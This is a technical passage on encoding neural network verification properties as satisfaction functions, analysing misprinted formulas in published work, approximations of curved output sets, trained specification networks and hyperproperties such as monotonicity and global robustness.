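| Robustness, 1,000 classes | 999 | 998 | 10 | 998 | 1,999 |

The last column uses the version with precomputed bounds. A level with an odd number of terms needs one more ReLU to carry the unpaired term forward.

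An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so adding three increases the count by one per cent. Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, call the number of extra neurons typically negligible for the ACAS Xu benchmarks and for common robustness properties. But neuron counts don't measure how much the extra layers loosen a verifier's bounds.

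### Choosing between correct translations

A literal translation isn't always the best one. The rule that either clear of conflict or weak left must have the lowest score becomes

$$\max\bigl(\min_{i \ne 1}(y_i - y_1),\ \min_{i \ne 2}(y_i - y_2)\bigr).$$

For the scores $(1, 1.1, 5, 6, 7)$, this gives only 0.1, even though both permitted advisories score far below the other three. The 0.1 is the gap between clear of conflict and weak left, which is irrelevant to the rule. If both score 1, the value is zero.

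Such ties are unavoidable when a network obeys the rule but recommends clear of conflict in one part of the input box and weak left in another. The scores change continuously, so the scores for these two recommendations must be equal somewhere in between. The margin is exactly zero there, so branch and bound with interval arithmetic may never finish.

The same rule has a simpler function, which compares the best permitted score with the best of the others:

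$$\min(y_3, y_4, y_5) - \min(y_1, y_2).$$

It has the same sign as the literal translation for every output, uses three two-way minima instead of seven operations, and gives 4 for both sets of scores above.

Elboher and colleagues use a sum instead of a maximum. To encode "$y_2 > y_1$ or $y_2 > y_3$", they add two neurons, $t_1 = [y_2 - y_1]^+$ and $t_2 = [y_2 - y_3]^+$, and compute $t_1 + t_2$. The sum is positive exactly when at least one of the inequalities holds. This works because the inequalities are strict and the test is "greater than zero". Every output would pass a test for "zero or more", since the sum is never negative.

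In their setting, the formula describes the unsafe set, and the verifier looks for an input that makes the sum positive. Reversing the sign turns the sum into a satisfaction function for the output set, which is "$y_2 \le y_1$ and $y_2 \le y_3$". More generally, if $f_1, \dots, f_k$ are satisfaction functions for $k$ conditions, then

$$-\bigl([-f_1]^+ + \dots + [-f_k]^+\bigr)$$

is a satisfaction function for their "and". It needs one ReLU per condition, all in a single layer, so ten-class robustness takes one level instead of four. The disadvantage is that every allowed output gets the value zero, so the margin no longer indicates how comfortably the network satisfies the property.

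### How such functions go wrong

The robustness and ACAS Xu formulas in the appendix to the preprint of Boetius and colleagues' 2023 paper both compare a score with itself, which puts a constant zero among the terms of the minimum or maximum. This does little harm to the robustness formula, which is an "and", since $\min(f, 0)$ is negative exactly when $f$ is. But the ACAS Xu rule is an "or", and $\max(f, 0)$ is never negative, so the formula can't detect a violation.

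Boetius and Leue's formula for "both inputs get the same class" contains the same kind of self-comparison. Because it is inside an "and", the sign is still right, but the value can't exceed 0. For the outputs $(5, 1)$ and $(4, 2)$, class 1 scores at least 2 higher than class 2 both times, but the formula gives 0.

In their experiments, Boetius and colleagues evidently didn't use the functions as printed. They repaired 34 networks that violated the ACAS Xu rule, but with the printed function they would have found no violations. For robustness, they set their repair tool a target of at least 0.0001 at each counterexample, which a function capped at zero can't reach. Yet 96 to 100 per cent of their repairs to a handwritten-digit classifier succeeded, depending on how they searched for counterexamples.

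The same appendix contains another slip, in the functions for a model that predicts a number's position in a sorted list. The prediction $y$ may differ from the true position $p$ by at most $\varepsilon$, so it must satisfy $y \ge p - \varepsilon$ and $y \le p + \varepsilon$. The functions should therefore be $y - p + \varepsilon$ and $p + \varepsilon - y$, but the paper gives the first as $y - p - \varepsilon$.

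If $p = 5000$ and $\varepsilon = 100$, predictions from 4900 to 5100 should pass. The printed lower function is $y - 5100$, so a perfect prediction of 5000 fails. Only 5100 satisfies both functions. The repair algorithm that Boetius and colleagues designed for these models requires both values to be at least 0.01, which no prediction can achieve with the printed functions. They report that the algorithm outperformed two earlier methods, so the code presumably has the correct sign.

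The ACAS Xu mistake would let a verifier "prove" a false property, whereas the wrong sign in the error limit would produce false alarms, which an engineer is likely to notice.

Swapping minimum and maximum is another easy mistake. Taking the maximum with 0 and the minimum with 1 moves a number into the range from 0 to 1. Boetius and Leue's description of this step swaps the two. Followed literally in the order they give, it would send every number to 1, because the minimum with 0 is at most 0, and the maximum of that with 1 is 1. They use the step to keep generated inputs inside the permitted box, so a verifier would check far fewer inputs than intended.

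The version with precomputed bounds can fail even when the formula is right. In the forbidden ACAS Xu output above, the smallest difference is −1.2, so a lower bound of −2 is valid and the function correctly gives −0.3. If the engineer uses 0 as the lower bound in all three maxima, the function gives 0.4 and accepts the forbidden output. A bound that is too high can only raise the result of a maximum, so in an "or" it hides violations.

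### Simple checks

A test network takes only a few numbers as input, so an engineer can check it by hand before attaching it to another network. The check needs at least one output that the rule clearly allows, one that it clearly forbids and one exactly on the boundary. The next table applies this check to the three misprinted functions, using the allowed and forbidden outputs from the worked examples and, for the lower error limit, the predictions 5000, 4800 and 4900.

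| Printed function | Allowed output | Forbidden output | Boundary output |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu rule | 0.3 | **0** (should be −0.3) | 0 |
| Robustness | **0** (should be 1.5) | −0.5 | 0 |
| Lower error limit | **−100** (should be 100) | **−300** (should be −100) | **−200** (should be 0) |

Testing the forbidden output reveals the ACAS Xu mistake, and testing the allowed output reveals the wrong sign in the error limit. All three robustness results have the right sign, so a reader will notice the robustness problem only by working out the expected value, not just its sign.

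Longer formulas need more test points. If the ACAS Xu maximum accidentally stopped at $y_4$, both outputs from the worked example would still give the right answer. But for the scores $(0.9, 0.4, 0.7, 0.7, 1.2)$, where only strong right scores higher than clear of conflict, the shortened function gives −0.2 instead of 0.3. The engineer should therefore test an "or" with one allowed output per atom, in which only that atom holds, and an "and" with one forbidden output per atom, in which only that atom fails. A ten-class robustness property is an "and" of nine atoms, so it needs nine such outputs.

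An engineer can also evaluate the logical formula with ordinary comparisons on thousands of random outputs and check that the test network always agrees. This catches wrong weights, swapped operations and invalid bounds, but not mistakes in the formula itself. In the preprint, the output set for the ACAS Xu rule includes the condition $y_1 \le y_1$, so the formula and the test network are both wrong but agree on every output. To catch such a mistake, the engineer has to take the expected answers from the plain-language rule.

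## Which output sets can a network describe exactly, and what happens when it only approximates?

An engineer can build a test network for any combination of linear inequalities from affine units, minima and maxima. Conversely, any output set that a ReLU network describes exactly is defined by a combination of linear inequalities.

### Sets with flat sides

A set of outputs is the non-negative set of some ReLU network (the points where the network's one output is zero or more) if and only if it is a union of finitely many closed polyhedra. A closed polyhedron is the set of points that satisfy a finite list of inequalities of the form $c^{\mathsf T} y \ge b$. It contains its boundary because the inequalities allow equality. It can be bounded like a cube, unbounded like a half-plane, or a single point.

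The max-min construction turns such a union into a network once each polyhedron is written as an "and" of atoms and the union as an "or" of those polyhedra.

To get from a network to such a union, fix every ReLU as either on or off. Each neuron is then an affine function of $y$. The points $y$ that fit this pattern satisfy one linear inequality per ReLU, so they form a polyhedron, and on it the whole network computes a single affine function $g$. Adding the inequality $g(y) \ge 0$ leaves a smaller polyhedron. A network with $n$ ReLUs has at most $2^n$ patterns, so its non-negative set is the union of at most $2^n$ of these smaller polyhedra. (A ReLU whose input is exactly zero fits both states, so each piece includes its boundary.)

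Take the network

$$f(y) = \mathrm{ReLU}(y) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(y - 1) - 0.5.$$

The network outputs $-0.5$ when $y$ is at most 0, $y - 0.5$ when $y$ is between 0 and 1, and $1.5 - y$ when $y$ is at least 1. The first piece is always negative. The second is non-negative from 0.5 to 1 and the third from 1 to 1.5, so the network describes the interval from 0.5 to 1.5.

This argument relies on a result that *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra* (2026) credits to Arora and colleagues (2018). A ReLU network can compute a function if and only if the function is continuous and is affine on each of finitely many convex polyhedral regions. Max pooling and absolute values meet this condition, so adding them to a ReLU network doesn't increase the range of sets it can describe.

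Ovchinnikov (2002), in *Max-Min Representation of Piecewise Linear Functions*, proved something stronger. Every function of this kind is a maximum of minima of its own affine pieces. The example above equals

$$\max\bigl(\min(-0.5,\ 1.5 - y),\ \min(y - 0.5,\ 1.5 - y)\bigr)$$

for every $y$. The first minimum is never non-negative and the second is non-negative from 0.5 to 1.5, so one can read the set straight off the formula. It also follows that an engineer who sticks to the max-min template loses nothing, since it can reproduce every ReLU test network's values as well as its signs.

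The template may be much larger than the network, though. $M$ affine pieces can form $2^M$ different minima, as *Learning Deep ReLU Networks Is Fixed-Parameter Tractable* (2020) points out, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that a few of them are enough. There are better guarantees about depth. *A Study of the Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) states that $\lceil\log_2(n+1)\rceil$ hidden layers are always enough for a function of $n$ outputs. *Representing MAX functions using two-hidden-layer ReLU networks* (2026) gives the best known bound, $\lceil\log_5\frac{n+1}{2}\rceil + 1$. For a classifier with 1,000 classes, that lowers the number from ten hidden layers to five. Nobody knows of a function that needs more than two hidden layers. But these results allow layers of any width, so a shallower test network doesn't necessarily need less computation.

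The word "finitely" excludes some simple-sounding sets, such as all numbers within 0.1 of a whole number. This rarely matters in verification, because a continuous network on a bounded input box has bounded outputs. If the outputs lie between −10 and 10, for example, 21 intervals cover every part of this set that they can reach.

### Closed sets and strict inequalities

A finite union of closed polyhedra is a closed set, and so is the set where a continuous function is non-negative, whether or not the function has flat pieces. If a sequence of allowed outputs approaches an output $y$, their satisfaction values are non-negative and, by continuity, approach the value at $y$. A limit of non-negative numbers can't be negative, so $y$ is allowed too. The requirement $y < 1$ therefore has no continuous satisfaction function, because 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on are all allowed and approach 1, which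 is not allowed.

One remedy is to test for "greater than zero" instead of "zero or more". The function $1 - y$ is positive exactly when $y < 1$. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) uses this convention and adds an output node that is positive if and only if the network respects the property. However, a strict test can't express $y \le 1$, and neither test can express $0 \le y < 1$.

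The other remedy, also used for negated atoms, is to keep the usual test and subtract a small number $\varepsilon$, which gives $1 - \varepsilon - y$. Proofs remain valid, but false alarms are possible.

If a requirement like $y < 1$ holds, a small enough $\varepsilon$ always exists, because a continuous network on a closed, bounded input set attains its largest output, which is therefore below 1. If the largest output is 0.9995, the verifier reports a false alarm with $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and can find a proof with any $\varepsilon$ up to 0.0005. If the largest output is exactly 1, the property is false, but the verifier may keep returning inputs with outputs slightly below 1, however small $\varepsilon$ gets.

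An "or" that mixes strict and non-strict inequalities is worse. Take the earlier rule that $y_1 > 1$ or $y_4 \ge 2$, and a network with one input $t$ between 0 and 1 whose outputs are $y_1 = 1 + t$ and $y_4 = 2 - t$. The network obeys the rule: at $t = 0$ the second condition holds, and for every larger $t$ the first one does. The tightened function is

$$\max(y_1 - 1 - \varepsilon,\ y_4 - 2) = \max(t - \varepsilon,\ -t),$$

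which is negative for every $t$ strictly between 0 and $\varepsilon$. No choice of $\varepsilon$ leads to a proof.

Classes have the same problem at their borders, since the closed sets of outputs for class 1 and class 2 must both contain the ties. Boetius and Leue acknowledge this in a footnote to their "same class" condition, which only requires the two outputs to share a highest-scoring class. The outputs $(3, 3)$ and $(1, 3)$ satisfy this condition because class 2 has a highest score in both. Software that breaks ties in favour of the lower-numbered class would still label the first output as class 1 and the second as class 2.

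### Curved boundaries

Suppose a network's two outputs give a position that must stay within distance 1 of the origin. The output set is the disc $y_1^2 + y_2^2 \le 1$, and no ReLU network describes it exactly. A point on the circle is never the midpoint of two other points in the disc, so a polyhedron inside the disc can touch the circle only at its finitely many corners. Finitely many such polyhedra therefore contain only finitely many points of the circle and cannot fill the disc.

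The function $1 - y_1^2 - y_2^2$ describes the disc exactly, but only a verifier that can bound squares can use it. *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) shows how to bound a broad class of functions. It writes a specification as a function $F(x, y)$ of the network's input and output that must be at most zero, so $-F$ serves as the satisfaction function.

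Their method replaces $F$ with a relaxation, a simpler set that encloses it. They call a specification convex-relaxable if there is an efficient procedure that takes $F$ and closed, bounded sets of inputs and outputs, and returns a closed, bounded, convex set containing the point $(x, y, F(x, y))$ for every $x$ and $y$ in those sets. A convex set contains the whole line segment between any two of its points, which makes maximising over it tractable. The verifier then maximises the last coordinate over this set, combined with similar enclosures for the network's ReLUs. If the maximum is below zero, $F$ is negative throughout and the specification holds. If it is above zero, the result is inconclusive, because the maximum may occur at a point the network never produces.

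One of their specifications says that a classifier's mistakes should be mild. Confusing a ship with a truck is better than confusing it with a frog. Each wrong label $j$ has a distance $d_j$ from the true label, whose own distance is 0, and the expected distance under the classifier's probabilities must not exceed a limit $\varepsilon$. The probabilities come from the softmax function, $e^{y_j} / \sum_k e^{y_k}$. Multiplying the inequality by the positive denominator leaves

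$$\sum_j e^{y_j} (d_j - \varepsilon) \le 0.$$

Suppose there are three classes at distances 0, 0.2 and 1, with $\varepsilon = 0.23$. For the scores $(3, 2, 1)$, the sum is about −2.75 and the specification holds. For $(3, 2, 2)$, the sum is about 0.85 and the specification fails, even though the correct class still scores one point higher than the others. The classifier assigns the most distant class a probability of 21 per cent, which raises the expected distance to 0.25.

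Qin and colleagues bound the exponential over a range of scores, using the curve itself as the lower bound and the straight line between its endpoints as the upper bound. For scores between 0 and 1, the line's value at 0.5 is 1.86, whereas the true value is 1.65. The bounds are looser when the range is wider.

They also tested two other specifications. In one, a system reads two handwritten digits and adds them, and the expected error of the sum must be at most 1. In the other, a network predicts the next state of a pendulum with friction, and the pendulum's energy must not increase. The energy depends on the square of the speed, so $F$ is quadratic. For quadratic functions, the relaxation introduces a new variable for each product of two quantities and uses the bounds on both to constrain it.

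To measure how much the relaxations lose, Qin and colleagues compared the share of test inputs around which they could prove the specification with the share around which a gradient-based search found no counterexample. The share around which the specification actually holds lies between the two. For the pendulum, which has only three state variables, they compared the proofs with a search over a grid of 239,000 points.

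| Specification | Size of input change | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Mild mistakes on CIFAR-10 images | up to 6/255 | under 0.9 |
| Sum of two digits | up to 2/255 | under 1.5 |
| Sum of two digits | 6/255 | about 13 |
| Pendulum energy | 0.02 | 4 (70.00 against 73.98 per cent) |
| Pendulum energy | 0.06 | 22 |

They suspect that the gap for the digits grows because the specification multiplies softmax probabilities. In the pendulum experiment, the relaxation was about ten times faster than the grid search. The grid search doesn't test the points between grid points, so 73.98 per cent is a very good estimate but not strictly a proof.

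Qin and colleagues also asked whether checking such specifications can reveal differences between models that test accuracy misses. They trained two pendulum models with similar test accuracy, one of them with an extra penalty for violating the energy rule. The penalised model provably satisfied the rule for inputs near about 64 per cent of the test points, compared with about 35 per cent for the other. Over 200 predicted steps, the penalised model followed the true motion closely and came to rest, while the other kept swinging. The comparison covers only two models, but the result fits the physics, since small energy errors add up over a long prediction.

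Quadratic output sets also appear in research on training. *Learning Neural Networks under Input-Output Specifications* (ul Abdeen, Yin and colleagues, 2022) allows any output set that is an intersection of finitely many quadratic inequalities in the inputs and outputs. One example is an ellipsoid, the set where $\lVert Cy + d \rVert_2 \le 1$ for some matrix $C$ and vector $d$. The disc is the case where $C$ is the identity and $d$ is zero. The paper derives a convex condition on the weights of a network with one hidden layer. Any network whose weights meet this condition satisfies the specification, so the specification can be imposed during training instead of checked on the finished network.

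### Approximating from inside and from outside

If a tool accepts only piecewise linear layers, the engineer has to approximate the disc. The function

$$f(y) = \min_{k = 0, \dots, 7}\ \bigl(r - y_1 \cos(45^\circ k) - y_2 \sin(45^\circ k)\bigr)$$

is the minimum of eight affine functions, and its non-negative set is a regular octagon whose sides are at distance $r$ from the centre. With $r = \cos(22.5^\circ) \approx 0.924$, the corners lie exactly on the circle. This octagon fits inside the disc and contains every point up to 0.924 of the radius. It covers 90 per cent of the disc's area. With $r = 1$, the octagon contains the whole disc instead, and its corners stick out to 1.082.

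The two octagons each satisfy one half of the definition of a satisfaction function. The inner one accepts only members of the output set, so if the verifier proves that the network stays inside the octagon, the network also stays inside the disc. But it rejects the output $(0.95, 0)$, which is in the disc, with a value of about −0.026, so a counterexample may be a false alarm. The outer octagon accepts all members, so every output it rejects is outside the disc and every counterexample is genuine. But it also accepts $(0.99, 0.4)$, which is at distance 1.07 from the centre, so a proof that the network stays inside this octagon doesn't show that it stays inside the disc.

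| Approximation | If the verifier finds a proof | If the verifier finds a counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Inner: accepts only members | The property holds | The property may or may not hold |
| Outer: accepts all members | The property may or may not hold | The property fails |

An engineer can run both checks, and the question is settled if the inner one gives a proof or the outer one gives a counterexample. Neither happens when some of the network's outputs fall outside the inner octagon but all stay inside the outer one. The engineer can then test the inner counterexample directly against $y_1^2 + y_2^2 \le 1$ to see whether it is genuine. If it is a false alarm, polygons with more sides will narrow the gap. An inner polygon with 16 sides contains every point up to 0.981 of the radius from the center, and one with 32 sides contains every point up to 0.995.

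The direction in which a constant is rounded also matters. With $r = 0.924$ instead of $\cos(22.5^\circ) = 0.92388\dots$, the corners lie slightly outside the circle, so the octagon is no longer an inner approximation. Rounding down to 0.923 is safe. Tools that take the unsafe set as input need an outer approximation of that set instead, such as the complement of an inner approximation of the output set.

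Polygons generalise badly to many outputs. In $n$ dimensions, a flat face at distance $r$ from the centre cuts off at most a fraction $e^{-nr^2/2}$ of the unit sphere's surface, and the faces of an inner approximation must together cut off all of it. With 100 outputs and $r = 0.924$, a minimum of affine functions would need more than $10^{18}$ faces. A network can be far smaller if it approximates each square separately. It can replace $y_i^2$ between −1 and 1 with 27 straight segments joining points on the curve. The segments are never below the curve and at most 0.0014 above it, so the sum over 100 outputs is too high by at most 0.14. One minus this sum gives an inner approximation that reaches 0.929 of the radius. This takes 26 ReLUs per output, or 2,600 in total.

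The same idea works for any continuous satisfaction function. *Tight Certified Robustness via Min-Max Representations of ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) proves that combinations of minima and maxima of affine functions can approximate a continuous function as closely as desired on a closed, bounded set. If the approximation $\tilde f$ is never off by more than $\varepsilon$, then $\tilde f - \varepsilon$ accepts only members and $\tilde f + \varepsilon$ accepts every member. Both guarantees require a proven value of $\varepsilon$. A function built by hand from known segments has one, but a function trained on examples usually doesn't.

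### Tests that are themselves trained

Some requirements have no formula to approximate. A car should brake when its camera shows a stop sign, but nobody can write down which combinations of pixel values show one. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, point out that if somebody could, there would be no need for machine learning. They propose training a second network, which they call a specification network, to recognise stop signs and using it in the specification. The requirement is then that if the specification network $g$ outputs "yes" for an image, the driving network $f$ outputs "decelerate" for the same image.

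As a satisfaction function, this is

$$\max\bigl(g_{\text{no}} - g_{\text{yes}},\ \min_i\,(f_{\text{decelerate}} - f_i)\bigr),$$

where $i$ runs over the other driving commands. The minimum and maximum are constructed as before, and only $g$ is trained. Xie and colleagues themselves don't attach a test network. They encode both networks as logical constraints and pass them to a modified version of Marabou, a verifier that needed no substantial changes to its core.

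They tried three kinds of property on small networks for handwritten digits and German traffic signs, with images of at most 28 by 28 pixels:

- If a specialised detector recognises class $c$, the classifier must output $c$.
- If an image resembles the training data and the classifier assigns it to class $c$, it must do so with high confidence. The specification network here is an autoencoder, which is trained to reproduce its input and usually fails on unfamiliar images. A small reproduction error therefore counts as resemblance.
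- Two networks with different architectures must give nearly the same outputs.

This produced 2,200 verification tasks, 2,000 of which were variants of the confidence property with different thresholds. For the digits, the tool ran out of time on one task and found counterexamples in all the others. For the traffic signs, it proved the detector property for every network and found counterexamples to the other two properties. Xie and colleagues had not trained the networks to satisfy the properties, and they stress that they weren't measuring speed or scale.

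The successful proofs are surprising because the detector property covers every possible input, including noise, and two separately trained networks would probably disagree on some of them. Xie and colleagues believe the low resolution of the images is responsible. Another possible explanation is that some detectors never output "yes", in which case the property holds trivially. Using the verifier to find an input on which the detector outputs "yes" would rule this out.

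Without the autoencoder, counterexamples to the confidence property were often random noise, and Xie and colleagues couldn't find any that looked close to the original data. The two they show with the autoencoder added look much more like real digits. An engineer debugging a network can learn more from counterexamples like these, but two are weak evidence of how often the autoencoder helps.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues had used a trained test on a much larger network in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, presented at the DATE conference in 2020. The network, developed by Audi, takes camera images and computes the next point for the car to steer towards. An example requirement is that it must never suggest steering far to the left when the road bends to the right. People label training images according to whether the road bends right, and a small classifier,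 the input property characteriser, learns to reproduce the labels. Its inputs are the values of neurons near the end of Audi's network instead of the pixels, so the verifier can ignore the earlier layers and analyse only the last few together with the characteriser.

The verifier still needs bounds on the values those neurons can take. Bounds calculated through the whole network would be very loose, so Cheng and colleagues recorded the smallest and largest values that occurred on the training images, and sometimes also the differences between neighbouring neurons. The proof then holds only while the neurons stay in the recorded ranges, and a monitor in the car has to raise a warning when they don't.

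With this method, they proved that the network never suggests steering far left on a right-hand bend, under the conditions described. They couldn't prove that it never suggests driving straight on, and they suspect that the network itself is at fault. For some conditions, the method failed before the proof stage. A characteriser trained to detect vehicles in adjacent lanes did little better than chance. They attribute this to the network discarding information that isn't needed for its output, so the last layers may no longer contain information about those vehicles.

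### What a proof relative to a trained test means

A trained test can err in both directions, so it is neither an inner nor an outer approximation. If the stop sign detector outputs "yes" for an image without a sign, the worst result is a false alarm, which a person can recognise by looking at the image. If it outputs "no" for an image with a sign, the satisfaction function accepts whatever the driving network does. The proof then doesn't cover that image, and there is no counterexample to reveal the error. The verifier has proved an exact statement about two networks, that $f$ brakes whenever $g$ outputs "yes". The proof doesn't show how well $g$ detects stop signs, so it doesn't establish that $f$ brakes at them.

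Cheng and colleagues explicitly assume in their proof that a characteriser with no errors on the training data also makes none on any other input, which they call perfect generalisation. If this assumption fails but the network behaves safely on the training images, the correctness claim holds with probability $1 - \gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the probability that an image shows a right-hand bend *and* the characteriser misses it.

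This figure can be falsely reassuring. If 5 per cent of images show a right-hand bend and the characteriser misses one bend in five, then $\gamma$ is 1 per cent and the guarantee is 99 per cent, but the proof leaves out a fifth of the bends it is supposed to cover. The miss rate among actual bends would be more useful. Both numbers are only estimates from labelled images, and they apply only to roads and weather like those in the sample, which in the experiment came from one segment of a German motorway.

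To address this worry, Xie and colleagues consider it crucial to train the specification network on different data from the network under test, and preferably with a different architecture and training settings, so that the two don't share systematic errors. They also suggest using networks from public repositories, or reference networks supplied by regulators or certification bodies. Independent training makes it less likely that both networks fail on the same image, but can't rule it out. If a sticker on a stop sign fools both networks, the car doesn't brake and the property still holds. Many people could test a regulator's network, and every manufacturer would face the same standard, but the network would need its own evidence of accuracy.

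Boetius and Leue take the opposite position on test networks. Theirs are "not trained but carefully constructed", and they call it central to their definition that these networks express the intended sets exactly. A proof then needs no assumption about generalisation. They can insist on exactness because their requirements, such as that an output must not rise when a certain input rises, already have formulas.

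An exact test may still check the wrong property. One of Boetius and Leue's examples is a fairness rule that requires people who differ only in a sensitive attribute to get the same classification. Their test network captures the rule without error, but they consider the rule too simple. A classifier that never receives the attribute satisfies the rule, yet withholding the attribute is known not to be enough for fairness in practice.

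## How are properties that compare several runs of a network encoded?

Checking that a network gives the same classification to people who differ only in a sensitive attribute takes more than one run. If the network rejects a woman's loan application, for example, the check needs a second run on the same application from a man. Monotonicity, the requirement that an output not rise when a certain input rises, also takes two runs to check.

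Local robustness needs only one run because the correct label of the original input is known. Global robustness requires the network's classification to be stable around every possible input, including unlabelled ones. A counterexample is therefore a pair of nearby inputs that the network classifies differently.

Global robustness can't require all nearby inputs to share a class. Suppose inputs range from 0 to 1, and any two inputs up to 0.1 apart must share a class. Then 0 and 0.1 share a class, 0.1 and 0.2 share a class, and so on up to 1, so the network gives every input the same class. A workable definition has to let the class change somewhere, because a useful classifier needs more than one class.

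A requirement that relates several runs of the same network is a hyperproperty. Like a property, it consists of two sets. The input set contains the groups of $v$ inputs that the requirement covers, and the output set contains the allowed combinations of $v$ inputs and their $v$ outputs. The network satisfies the hyperproperty if every group in the input set, together with its outputs, is in the output set. The output set has to include the inputs because some requirements permit a larger difference between outputs when the inputs are further apart.

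### A generator in front and a test network behind

Boetius and Leue describe both sets with small hand-built networks and call the result a Neural-Network-Defined Hyperproperty. An input generator, $\mathrm{net}_{\mathrm{In}}$, turns each point $w$ in a bounded box $\mathcal{W}$ of free variables into $v$ inputs, and the groups of inputs it can produce make up the input set. A test network, $\mathrm{net}_{\mathrm{Sat}}$, receives all $v$ inputs and their $v$ outputs and returns a number that is non-negative exactly when the combination is allowed.

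The combined network contains $v$ copies of the network under test, one for each generated input:

$$\mathrm{net}'(w) = \mathrm{net}_{\mathrm{Sat}}\bigl(x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(v)},\ \mathrm{net}(x^{(1)}), \dots, \mathrm{net}(x^{(v)})\bigr), \quad \text{where } (x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(v)}) = \mathrm{net}_{\mathrm{In}}(w).$$

Their Theorem 1 states that the network satisfies the hyperproperty if and only if $\mathrm{net}'(w) \ge 0$ for every $w$ in $\mathcal{W}$. The proof only applies the definitions. The generator produces every group in the input set and no others, so checking every $w$ in $\mathcal{W}$ checks exactly those groups. For each group, the sign of the test network's output shows whether the combination is allowed. If the verifier finds a $w$ with $\mathrm{net}'(w) < 0$, running the generator on that $w$ gives inputs that violate the hyperproperty.

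The theorem turns a question about several runs into the canonical form, with one box and one output. It depends on the generator being exact, because a proof wouldn't cover any groups the generator missed, and any extra groups it produced could cause false alarms.

Program verifiers have long used the same technique, called self-composition, of copying what they check. According to *Products of Recursive Programs for Hypersafety Verification (Extended Version)* (2025), it was the first way of reducing properties that compare several runs to ordinary ones. The paper calls combined programs conceptually straightforward for code without recursion. A feed-forward network has no recursion, so copying it only means duplicating the nodes of its graph and reusing the weights. The verifier must still accept general graphs, because the generated inputs go both to the copies and directly to the test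 network. α,β-CROWN, a verifier that combines bound propagation with branch and bound, already supports such graphs, and Boetius and Leue consider it promising for that reason.

### Monotonicity with numbers

Take a network with two inputs, $x_1$ between 0 and 4 and $x_2$ between 0 and 1, and the output

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(2 - x_1) + 0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 3) + x_2.$$

The requirement is that $y$ does not rise when $x_1$ rises and $x_2$ stays the same. But $y$ falls until $x_1 = 2$, stays level until $x_1 = 3$ and then rises, so the requirement fails.

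Comparing two values of $x_1$ requires knowing which is larger, but a box can't express the condition that one variable is at most another. The generator therefore takes two free variables $a$ and $b$ in any order and sorts them, setting $x_1$ to $\min(a, b)$ in the first input and $\max(a, b)$ in the second. One ReLU is enough to compute both. If $r = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b)$, the minimum is $a - r$ and the maximum is $b + r$. A third free variable, $s$, is the value of $x_2$ in both inputs. The test network then subtracts the second output from the first.

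| $(a, b, s)$ | $r$ | First input | Second input | Two outputs | Test value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 0.5) | 2 | (1, 0.5) | (3, 0.5) | 1.5 and 0.5 | 1 |
| (1, 3, 0.5) | 0 | (1, 0.5) | (3, 0.5) | 1.5 and 0.5 | 1 |
| (2, 2, 0.5) | 0 | (2, 0.5) | (2, 0.5) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 |
| (4, 3, 0.5) | 1 | (3, 0.5) | (4, 0.5) | 0.5 and 1 | −0.5 |

The last row is a counterexample. Without sorting, the first row would have compared the outputs in the wrong order and given −1, a false alarm. Comparing an input with itself, as in the third row, always gives zero, so even a monotone network has a margin of zero.

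Boetius and Leue's own generator differs from this one because it sorts the values of the chosen input but lets all the other inputs vary independently between the two runs. In the example, it could produce the inputs $(2, 0)$ and $(2, 1)$, whose outputs are 0 and 1. The test value is then −1, even though $x_1$ is the same in both runs.

This makes the printed requirement much stronger than ordinary monotonicity. Two inputs that agree on the chosen coordinate can appear in either order, so neither output may be larger than the other and the two must be equal. The output can therefore depend only on the chosen coordinate. Using the same values for the other coordinates in both inputs, as in the table, gives the usual requirement and reduces the number of free variables from $2n$ to $n + 1$ for a network with $n$ input coordinates.

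### Robustness everywhere

Boetius and Leue encode two definitions of global robustness, which differ in how they let the classifier change its answer. One requires that if two inputs differ by at most $\delta$ in every coordinate, every score differs by at most $\varepsilon$. The free variables are an input $x$ and a shift $\tau$, whose coordinates lie between $-\delta$ and $\delta$. The generator returns $x$ and $x + \tau$, after moving any coordinate of $x + \tau$ outside the permitted range to the nearest endpoint. For example, if pixels run from 0 to 1, a pixel at 0.95 with a shift of 0.1 becomes 1 instead of 1.05.

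This generator produces exactly the right pairs. Moving a coordinate back into its range can only bring it closer to $x$, so no pair is too far apart. Conversely, any two permitted inputs within $\delta$ of each other appear when $\tau$ is their difference. The test network computes

$$\varepsilon - \max_j \bigl|y^{(1)}_j - y^{(2)}_j\bigr|.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.25 and the outputs are $(2, 1.1)$ and $(1.8, 1.4)$, the largest difference is 0.3 and the value is −0.05.

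Under this definition, the class can still change, but only near inputs whose two highest scores are close. If every score moves by at most $\varepsilon$, the gap between two scores shrinks by at most $2\varepsilon$, so a proof guarantees the same class around every input whose highest score leads by more than $2\varepsilon$.

The other definition uses the extra class described earlier, which a classifier assigns to inputs where it isn't robust. Regions with different ordinary classes must then have a strip of the extra class between them. The generator is the same as before, and the test network is the maximum of minima from the earlier section on logical formulas. This definition lets a classifier reject meaningless noise instead of treating it consistently. But a classifier that assigns the extra class to every input also passes, so a proof means little unless we also know how often the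 classifier assigns an ordinary class.

### Lipschitz continuity and fairness

Lipschitz continuity limits how fast the outputs can change. With a limit of $K$, outputs may differ by at most $K$ times the difference between the inputs, measuring both differences by the largest coordinate. The generator passes on two freely chosen inputs unchanged, and the test network computes

$$K \max_i \bigl|x^{(1)}_i - x^{(2)}_i\bigr| - \max_j \bigl|y^{(1)}_j - y^{(2)}_j\bigr|.$$

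If $K = 2$ and two inputs differ by 0.4, their outputs may differ by at most 0.8, so an output difference of 0.9 gives a satisfaction value of −0.1. A proof for some $K$ also proves the first kind of global robustness for every $\delta$, with $\varepsilon = K\delta$. The reverse doesn't hold, because a network whose scores jump by 0.2 over a tiny distance can still stay within a limit of $\varepsilon = 0.25$.

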